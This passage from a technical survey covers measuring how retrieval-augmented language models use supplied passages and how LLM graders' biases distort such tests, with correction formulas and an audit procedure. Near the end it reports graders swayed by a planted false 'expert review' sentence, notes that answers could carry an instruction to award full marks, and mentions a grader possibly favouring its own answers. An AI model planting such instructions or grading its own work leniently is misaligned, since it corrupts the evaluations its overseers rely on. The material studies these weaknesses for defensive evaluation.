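which requires *p* to be above 80%. The size of the penalty affects the ranking. With a penalty of 4, Gemini's product comes second and CustomGPT.ai's third, but with a penalty of 9 they change places. It is more informative to publish the separate rates and let readers choose a penalty that suits their own use.

The study by do Rosario and colleagues treats every canary answer as coming from the model's memory. That is reasonable for correct answers, but a wrong answer could also come from a misread document. Glockner and colleagues showed this with fictional news, where memory can't be the source. They removed an article containing one of the two facts a question needed and gave models the option "unanswerable". GPT-4 Turbo answered 88% of these questions correctly with all the articles, but recognised only 25% as unanswerable when one was missing. In the models they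 examined more closely, the most common mistake when the linking fact was missing was to answer as though it were still there. A canary therefore measures whether a model declines when it should, and only some failures to decline involve memory.

Canaries would be more useful if designers made them deliberately. Deleting the sentence that answers a question gives two versions of the same document, and a good reader should answer from the original and decline when given the edited version. This also exposes systems that decline too often. Most of CustomGPT.ai's refusals were on questions the documents did answer, usually because its search had found nothing.

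The test also needs more than 18 questions. A rate near 20% has a margin of error of about 18 points with 18 questions, but about 6 points with 200.

### Comparing the output with and without the passage

Closed-book tests compare only whether answers are right. A finer comparison uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *RePCS*, run a model once with the retrieved passages and once without, then calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

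Z = Σ P_with log(P_with / P_without).

The sum runs over the possible words. If *Z* is below a threshold, the method flags the answer as memorised, on the grounds that the passages made almost no difference.

Suppose that, without a passage, a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to 1620 being the year of the Battle of White Mountain and 0.10 to all other years combined. If the other years are counted as one outcome, *Z* is about 0.02 when a passage that also gives 1620 raises the probability of 1620 to 0.95, and about 2.0 when a passage that gives 2013 lowers it to 0.05.

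The low value in the first case doesn't mean that the model ignored the passage. It may have read every word and found that it agreed. The same problem appears in the researchers' own model of how passages work, which treats the output as a mixture,

P_with = (1 − η)P_without + ηQ,

where *Q* is the distribution the passage alone would produce and η is the passage's influence, from 0 to 1. If the passage supports exactly what the model already believed, *Q* equals P_without. Then P_with equals P_without too, and *Z* is zero whatever the value of η, even if the answer came entirely from the passage.

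A small difference is therefore good evidence of reliance on memory only when the passage contradicts the answer the model would give without it. Even then, the model may have read the passage and rejected it. A large difference shows that the passage changed the output, but not that the model understood it. For example, the model could produce a large difference by beginning its answer with "According to the passage" while still giving the same year.

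In a test with 10,000 questions about wireless networks, the method separated "memorised" from "clean" questions with an AUC of 0.918. When Le and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of the memorised questions, the method also flagged 36% of the clean ones. If only a tenth of a system's answers came from memory, fewer than a quarter of the answers flagged at that threshold would be memorised.

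The labels are also doubtful. The researchers counted a question as memorised if its answer was in a fixed database, and as clean if it needed fresh network data, but they did not establish that the models had memorised the database. The three models, CodeGen, Toolformer and InstructGPT, are several years old. The method needs few resources and could help an evaluator choose answers to inspect, but the evaluator can't tell from its score where a particular answer came from.

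### Four versions of every question

Each of these methods misses something that another measures, so it makes sense to combine them on the same questions. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) came close to this. It tested GPT-4o on 100 questions about common misconceptions, first without any passages, then with three Wikipedia passages, with three false passages, and with two mixtures of the two kinds.

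GPT-4o answered 74 questions correctly without passages. It got 42 of those wrong when given the false passages and 28 wrong when given the Wikipedia passages, so the false text accounts for a net increase of only 14 errors. An automatic search had chosen the Wikipedia passages, and some of them may not have contained the answer. The study had no condition with irrelevant passages, so it can't show whether extra text of any kind would have caused the 28 errors.

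A full design would ask each question in four ways: with no passage, with a passage that agrees with the true answer, with one that contradicts it, and with an irrelevant one that doesn't contain the answer. The table shows how models with different habits would answer when asked for the date of the Battle of White Mountain, if they remember the right year and the prompt tells them to use only the passage. The irrelevant passage describes the Battle of Breitenfeld, fought in 1631 during the same war.

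| What the model does | No passage | Passage gives 1620 | Passage gives 1623 | Passage about Breitenfeld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and follows the instruction | 1620 | 1620 | 1623 | "Not stated" |
| Always answers from memory | 1620 | 1620 | 1620 | 1620 |
| Reads, but uses memory if the passage has no answer | 1620 | 1620 | 1623 | 1620 |
| Copies any year it sees | 1620 | 1620 | 1623 | 1631 |

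The four habits look identical in the first two columns, which are the only results an ordinary test and a closed-book check provide. The contradicting passage identifies the model that always answers from memory, and the irrelevant passage separates the other three.

The false year should be believable, so 1623 is better than 2013. Anything else in the passage that depends on the date has to change with it. The irrelevant passage should be about as long as the others and contain an answer of the same type, or the test won't detect a model that copies. Before using the test, the designer should have people answer every question from each passage and drop the questions they get wrong.

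Each version needs a separate conversation, since an earlier answer can influence a later one. The three prompts with passages should have identical instructions, including permission to reply "not stated". The prompt without a passage has to request an answer from memory instead.

In an invented example, models A and B each answer 100 questions. Both get 90 right with the agreeing passage and 60 right without a passage. The formula therefore estimates that each model finds the answer in the passage for 75% of the questions it can't answer from memory.

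| Passage | Response | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | 60 | 60 |
| Agreeing | Correct | 90 | 90 |
| Contradicting | Passage's answer | 84 | 45 |
| Contradicting | Remembered answer | 4 | 45 |
| Contradicting | Anything else | 12 | 10 |
| Irrelevant | "Not stated" | 95 | 54 |
| Irrelevant | Remembered answer | 3 | 40 |
| Irrelevant | Anything else | 2 | 6 |

All of the remembered answers come from the 60 questions that each model could answer without a passage. A gave its remembered answer instead of the passage's on 4 of those (7%), and B did so on 45 (75%). Suppose both gave the passage's answer on 30 of the other 40. Then B can read as well as A when it has no answer to remember, but it often doesn't use the passage when it has one. A is clearly the better choice for a company whose prices or rules change, but neither the ordinary score nor the closed-book correction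 would show this.

B may still have read the passages that agree with its memory, but a buyer usually needs to know what B does when a passage contradicts its memory.

An evaluator who uses this design should report:

- The full set of responses for each version, including refusals and answers that match neither source.
- The override rate on questions the model could answer without a passage, and its accuracy with the agreeing passage on the rest.
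- How many questions each rate covers. With 60 questions, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points.
- The override rate on questions that both models knew, when comparing two models. Otherwise, one may look more stubborn only because it knows a different set of facts.
- How well people did with each passage, and how many questions the designer dropped.
- The exact prompts and the spread of results across several wordings.

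The gap between two of the versions is not enough to judge a model, because a model that does badly on both can have a small gap. In the test by Tighidet and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B lost only 1.4 points when the names changed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.4. But Llama answered just 77% of the invented questions correctly, against Claude's 92%. A gap of a few points is also a larger relative change when a model starts with few errors. Claude's 3.4-point drop nearly doubled its error rate, from 4.3% to 7.7%.

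## How can a grader's bias be detected and corrected?

A grader that sometimes marks correct answers wrong lowers a model's score. If it does this more often when the reference contradicts its memory, it also creates a difference between conditions that researchers can mistake for a weakness in the tested model. Kochelka and colleagues had two graders mark the same texts, and one of the graders, used alone, would have led the researchers to make this mistake.

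### Two graders, one set of texts

The researchers took their facts from questions that Czech and Slovak speakers had written about local subjects. A language model turned each question and answer into a set of one to nine short statements. The researchers then made a counterfactual version of each set by randomly swapping names, places and dates for others of the same type, and a fictional version by using invented names instead. They had the original and both altered versions for 912 sets.

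Nine models, with up to 122 billion parameters, turned every set of facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. This produced more than 100,000 texts, too many to mark by hand, so graders scored each one from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the supplied facts. The marking prompt included an instruction never to penalise implausibility.

To check the graders, the researchers scored 540 texts themselves and used the results to improve the prompt. They then scored another 108 texts to test the graders on new material. The table shows how well each grader agreed with the researchers, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily.

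| Grader | 540 texts used to improve the prompt | 108 new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.56 | 0.35 |

The researchers chose Kimi K3 as the main grader because Claude Opus 5 was too expensive to run on everything. Kimi gave the factual texts an average of 4.49, the fictional ones 4.46 and the counterfactual ones 4.44, a penalty of 0.05 for counterfactual input. DeepSeek's scores for the same texts showed a penalty of 0.18. If the researchers had used only DeepSeek, they could have reported a clear conflict between the models' memory and the supplied facts.

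### Why overall agreement hid the difference

The two penalties differ by 0.13 points. DeepSeek could produce that difference by scoring one in eight counterfactual texts a point too low. Since a third of the hand-marked texts were counterfactual, this would change about 4% of its scores. DeepSeek already disagreed with the researchers on 45% of the 540 texts, so another 4% would not stand out. Mistakes spread evenly over the three versions can lower agreement much more without affecting the comparison between versions.

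The measure of agreement also depends heavily on disagreements about language, which are unrelated to memory. These made up most of the largest disagreements, and the measure gives a four-point disagreement 16 times the weight of a one-point disagreement. Upper Sorbian made up a quarter of the texts but 80% of the cases where one grader gave a 1 and the other a 5, often because the graders disagreed about whether the text was in the right language.

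DeepSeek's poor result on the 108 new texts did show that it was an unreliable grader, but not which version of the facts its errors favoured. To find that out, researchers have to compare the grader with people separately for each version. Kochelka and colleagues report this comparison for Kimi. It scored factual texts 0.35 points higher than people did, fictional ones 0.25 higher and counterfactual ones 0.16 higher. Its extra leniency towards factual texts was therefore

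0.35 − 0.16 = 0.19,

almost four times the penalty it measured. If the same leniency applied to the whole dataset, the real penalty would be 0.05 − 0.19 = −0.14, which would mean that the models were slightly *more* faithful to false facts.

That conclusion would go too far, because the researchers deliberately chose many difficult texts for hand-marking. In the full dataset, 70% of texts got the top score from both graders, which leaves less room for leniency. The 0.19 also has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way, given 216 hand-marked texts per version and errors as large as Kimi's. The study therefore can't establish whether there is any penalty, and the researchers describe the effect as small and hard to separate from the grader's bias.

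It is also unclear whether the graders' memory caused the bias. When the researchers asked the graders to classify the texts, DeepSeek called 45% of the counterfactual ones factual, and Kimi called 44% of the factual ones counterfactual. Neither graded the texts it classified as counterfactual more harshly than people did. The random substitutions may instead have lowered the scores by making sentences awkward. Both graders also gave counterfactual texts lower marks for fluency, which doesn't depend on truth, by 0.07 points for Kimi and 0.20 for DeepSeek.

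### How misgrading creates a false effect

When a grader only passes or fails answers, we can calculate the damage. Let *t* be the share of answers that are really correct, *s* the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and *f* the share of incorrect answers that it passes. (This *f* is an error rate, unlike the *f* in the earlier calculation with GPT-4o.) The grader then reports a score of

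p = st + f(1 − t).

Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, whether the passage agrees with its memory or contradicts it. The grader passes 2% of incorrect answers in both conditions. It passes 98% of correct answers when there is no conflict, but only 60% when the reference contradicts its memory. The 60% is realistic, because GPT-4o passed about that share of matching answers when Lee and colleagues gave it plausible false references on SciQ. The reported scores are

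- without conflict: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.788
- with conflict: 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.484

The score falls by 30 points although the model did equally well in both conditions. Anyone who saw only the scores would probably conclude that the model often ignores passages that contradict its memory.

If we know *s* and *f*, we can undo the error. Collecting the terms with *t* gives p = f + (s − f)t, and therefore

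t = (p − f) / (s − f).

In the example, this gives 0.768 / 0.96 = 0.80 without conflict and 0.464 / 0.58 = 0.80 with conflict, so the false effect disappears.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for graders. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. In a labelled sample, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used those rates to correct their estimates for 65,704 pairs, and listed as a limitation that the correction assumes the same rates for all of them.

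### Why each condition needs its own error rates

A memory conflict violates that assumption. If an evaluator measures *s* only on ordinary questions and uses 0.98 for both conditions, the corrected scores are 80% and 48%, and the false effect grows from 30 points to 32. Pooling labels from both conditions gives an average *s* of 0.79, corrected scores of almost 100% and 60%, and an even larger false effect of 39 points. Using the same two rates for both conditions divides the difference between the two scores by *s* − *f*, which is less than 1 for any imperfect grader, so the difference grows.

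Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the correction still works if the labelled sample has a different share of correct answers from the test. Evaluators can therefore choose which answers to label, as long as the grader's error rate on correct answers is the same in both sets, and so is its error rate on incorrect answers. That condition fails if the labelled answers all have familiar, true references and the test has false ones.

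The same problem arises when comparing two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but with Mistral Large as the grader, it scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The grader was much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma (s − f of about 0.09) than for Qwen (0.38). The result shows that evaluators need to measure error rates for each model as well as for each condition, although the study didn't test memory conflict.

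### When the correction is unstable

Because the formula divides by *s* − *f*, it magnifies every error in the other numbers. On SciQ with random swaps, the small reasoning version of Qwen-3 passed 93% of the answers that matched the false reference and 76% of those that didn't. Its *s* − *f* was about 0.17, so a one-point error in the reported score would become a six-point error in the corrected one. If *s* equals *f*, the verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets the minimum requirement that *s* be greater than *f*. Qwen-2.5-72B didn't meet it on the same questions, because it passed matching answers less often than non-matching ones.

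A biased grader can make the correction a poor use of human labels well before that point. Using the variance formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, the approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/n + t²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − t)²f(1 − f)/m₀ ] / (s − f),

where *n* is the number of answers the grader marks, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers in the human-labelled sample. Suppose the grader in the example marks 1,000 answers in each condition, and people label another 200, of which 160 are correct and 40 incorrect. The margin is about 3 points without conflict and 12 points with it. Ignoring the grader and using only the 200 human labels gives a margin of about 5.5 points in both conditions. The correction is therefore worth using where the grader is good, but where it is biased the human labels are better on their own.

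The trade-off also exists in real data. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. None gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

A method called PPI++ starts with the average of the human labels, then adjusts it using the difference between the grader's pass rate on the full test and its pass rate on the labelled answers. The less informative the grader is, the smaller the adjustment. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 5. Correcting each model's score with its own error rates gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was better.

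All of these methods correct an average but can't identify which verdicts were wrong, so a researcher who wants to study the model's failures still needs someone to read them.

### Better prompts

Reducing a grader's bias is better than correcting for it afterwards. Lee and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o's marking prompt in the swapped-reference experiment. Each cell shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when a false reference replaced the true one, with random swaps before the slash and plausible swaps after it.

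| Dataset | Standard prompt | Told to use only the reference | Examples of swapped references | Reason before the verdict | Majority vote over several reasoned verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.3 / 13.0 | 22.5 / 11.2 | 33.3 / 15.6 | 40.3 / 8.1 | 42.7 / 7.1 |
| SciQ | 48.7 / 22.0 | 34.1 / 20.2 | 49.2 / 26.6 | 66.2 / 17.8 | 65.4 / 11.8 |
| PopQA | 27.1 / 10.9 | 18.5 / 10.4 | 25.9 / 12.4 | 15.7 / 2.3 | 16.7 / 2.0 |
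| FreshQA | 32.8 / 8.4 | 21.5 / 7.4 | 28.4 / 9.2 | 35.0 / 2.1 | 39.6 / 1.9 |

Telling GPT-4o to use only the reference helped on every dataset, but only a little with plausible swaps. Adding examples made results on plausible swaps worse. Having GPT-4o write out its reasoning reduced the loss with plausible swaps on all four datasets but increased it with random swaps on three, seemingly because it makes GPT-4o more likely to reject an absurd reference. PopQA may be the exception because most of its questions ask for a person and a random swap supplies another person.

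A well-designed counterfactual test uses believable references, so the figures for plausible swaps are more relevant. Reasoning is worth trying for these swaps, but even the best result on SciQ was a loss of about 12 points. The choice of marking prompt also matters. With a different published prompt, GPT-4o's loss on SciQ was 74 points for random swaps and 44 for plausible ones.

Another idea is to tell the grader which references are false. Kochelka and colleagues added a line to the prompt that identified each set of facts as factual, fictional or counterfactual. DeepSeek's scores for counterfactual texts rose by 0.25 points, while its scores for factual ones stayed about the same. The gap between the two narrowed, but DeepSeek's agreement with people fell from 0.59 to 0.50, so it had become more lenient without becoming more accurate. A narrower gap is therefore not enough to show that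 a change has corrected the bias. Kimi's scores changed no more than they might between two runs of the same prompt.

### Better graders

Replacing GPT-4o as the grader helped more than any of these prompts. With plausible swaps, GPT-5 lost at most 1.3 points on any of the four datasets, and the 30-billion-parameter reasoning version of Qwen-3 lost at most 3.5. Qwen-3, unlike GPT-5, had not written the plausible references.

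Having a grader reason more doesn't guarantee better grading. When Kochelka and colleagues switched GPT-5.6 Sol from low to high reasoning effort, it wrote about twice as much reasoning. Its agreement with people improved slightly on the 540 texts but not on the 108 new ones. When reasoning graders make errors, they also tend to be too lenient, so an evaluator who measures only how many correct answers they pass will miss these errors.

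Developers could also train graders on conflict cases, where the right verdict requires following a reference that contradicts the grader's memory. Lee and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. The training data would need plenty of answers that don't match the false reference, or the grader might learn to pass more answers. Sun and colleagues also point out that a model that relies more heavily on supplied text may be easier to manipulate through that text. This is a risk for graders because they read answers written by the model they are marking, and an answer could include an instruction to award full marks.

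### Marking without a grader

Some tests don't need a model as the grader. Sun and colleagues instead used multiple-choice tasks in which the tested model wrote an explanation and then chose from four options, and a program could mark the choice. Memorised facts can't bias the program, but the format changes what the test measures. The options may remind the tested model of its memorised answer, and choosing the passage's answer is easier than writing it.

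Exact matching keeps the question open-ended and compares the answer with the reference character by character. It works well for a year or a number. For longer answers, it rejects correct responses that are worded differently, and the rate of this error can differ between conditions. If the benchmark lists six accepted spellings of each true answer but only one of each invented answer, the program will reject more correct answers in the counterfactual condition, so its *s* will be lower there, like that of a grader with a memory conflict. Designers should therefore list the same kinds of variants for both.

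A practical compromise is to ask for a short answer in a fixed form, have a program mark exact matches as correct, and send only the rest to a grader. The grader then doesn't have to judge the simplest cases, including many that GPT-4o got wrong.

Automatic faithfulness scores are not a safe substitute. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested how models handle three-part questions when the supplied material covers only some of the parts. RAGAS, a popular tool that calculates the share of a response's statements that the material supports, flagged all 20 responses in a hand-marked sample, including the five that Mohammadi considered clean. This was partly because it counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. A tool like this would penalise correct behaviour in a test where "not stated" is sometimes the right answer.

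### Panels of graders

If one grader is unreliable, an evaluator might use three from different companies and take the majority verdict. This works when the graders make different mistakes, but not when they have all memorised the same fact, which is likely for the well-known facts that benchmarks tend to test.

Majority voting reliably improves verdicts only if the graders are usually right to begin with. On SciQ with randomly swapped references, Llama-3.3-70B passed only 30% of the answers that matched the false reference, Qwen-2.5-32B passed 23% and GPT-4o passed 14%. If their errors were independent, at least two of them would pass the same answer only about 13% of the time, so the panel would do worse than any single grader. Even if their passes overlapped as favourably as possible, the majority would pass no more than 34% of the answers, because the three pass rates add up to 67% and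 a majority needs at least two passes.

Averaging graders' penalties has a similar limit. The average of Kimi's and DeepSeek's is 0.11, but there is no reason to think this is closer to the truth than Kimi's 0.05. A panel is more useful for finding answers for people to check. They can read those on which the graders disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree, because errors caused by a belief the graders share will appear only where they agree.

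### Graders that gather their own evidence

Some graders can now run code, query databases and inspect files before giving a verdict, which might make them less dependent on memorised facts and claims in the prompt. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four such graders on whether AI agents had completed tasks such as moving a database. The researchers added one false sentence to the prompt, stating that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite of the verdict the grader had given without that sentence.

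The sentence overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. In most of the overturned verdicts from the two Claude graders, the grader investigated and stated the right conclusion, then gave the verdict in the note instead. In one case, it confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved but still failed the agent. These graders changed their verdicts slightly more often in longer investigations.

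The best of several remedies tried on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a single line telling it that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should judge from the evidence. With that line, the note overturned 5% of correct verdicts instead of 18%, but it also led the grader to correct only 12% of wrong verdicts instead of 30%. Requiring the grader to cite evidence for each criterion barely helped, as the note still overturned 16% of correct verdicts.

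This is indirect evidence about memory, because the false claim was in the prompt. The grader relied too much on supplied text, the opposite of GPT-4o's error with swapped references. Still, the result shows that a grader with access to decisive evidence may not base its verdict on it.

In a counterfactual test, gathering evidence could worsen the grader's bias. If the reference dates the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, a grader that searches the web will find 1620 and have more reason to fail an answer that correctly gives 2013. The warning about earlier reviews could also worsen the bias, since a grader might apply it to the reference. Tools are useful for checking whether a claim about the world is true or a program works, but a grader comparing an answer with a reference should see only the question, the reference and the answer.

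### An audit for a small team

A team can test its own grader for this bias without a large budget. The procedure works for a benchmark that has four versions of every question.

1. **Swap the references.** Take about 100 questions from the benchmark and write a believable false reference for each. Pair the true and false references with answers that match them and answers that don't, and have the grader mark all four combinations. The right verdicts are known in advance, so this needs little human work. With 100 answers per combination, a pass rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is enough to detect a bias as large as GPT-4o's.
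2. **Have people mark real answers.** Tidy, prepared answers are easier to grade than what models actually write. Draw a random sample from each condition and have people mark it against the reference, without seeing the grader's verdict or the name of the tested model. If the team adds extra answers that the grader failed, because these are more interesting, it must weight them down again when calculating the error rates.
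3. **Calculate *s* and *f* separately for each condition and each tested model.** Report the counts as well as the percentages.
4. **Run a second grader, from another developer, on the same answers.** Compare the *difference between conditions* under each grader, as well as the average scores. Run the first grader twice too. When Kochelka and colleagues repeated an identical prompt, 9% of Kimi's scores and 11% of DeepSeek's changed.

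For the grader in the worked example, with 200 human-marked answers in each condition, the report might look like this:

| | Passage agrees with memory | Passage contradicts memory |
|---|---|---|
| Answers people marked correct | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Correct answers the grader passed (*s*) | 157 of 160 (98%) | 96 of 160 (60%) |
| Incorrect answers the grader passed (*f*) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
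| Verdicts that agreed with people | 98% | 67.5% |
| Grader's score on 1,000 other answers | 78.8% | 48.4% |
| Corrected score | 80% ± 3 | 80% ± 12 |
| Score from human marks alone | 80% ± 5.5 | 80% ± 5.5 |

Across both conditions, the grader agreed with people on 83% of the answers, a rate many teams would accept. Nearly all of its errors were in one condition, which can be seen only in the separate columns. At a minute per answer, the 400 human marks would take less than seven hours.

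People make mistakes too, so two people should mark at least some of the answers. Mohammadi, working alone, marked three small samples by hand. In one, the grader disagreed with him on 12 of 30 items, and on rereading he found that he had been wrong on five of them. Agreement also depended on the marking rules, falling from 28 out of 30 under the first version to 18 after he added a category for correct answers that included an unsupported claim. A team should therefore repeat the human check whenever it changes the rules, the prompt or the grader.

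His results also show why the second grader matters. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded both its own responses and those of the other tested model, it came out 10 points more accurate, with an interval from 1 to 19. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the same responses, the difference was −2 points, with an interval from −11 to 8. Claude Haiku 4.5 may have favoured its own answers, although it was also a more lenient grader in general. Both graders came from Anthropic, and a grader from another developer would have been a stronger check.

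If two graders disagree about the difference between conditions, the team should rely on the human marks. If there are too few human marks to settle it, the team can mark more answers or report that the test doesn't show a difference. It shouldn't pick the grader whose result it prefers.
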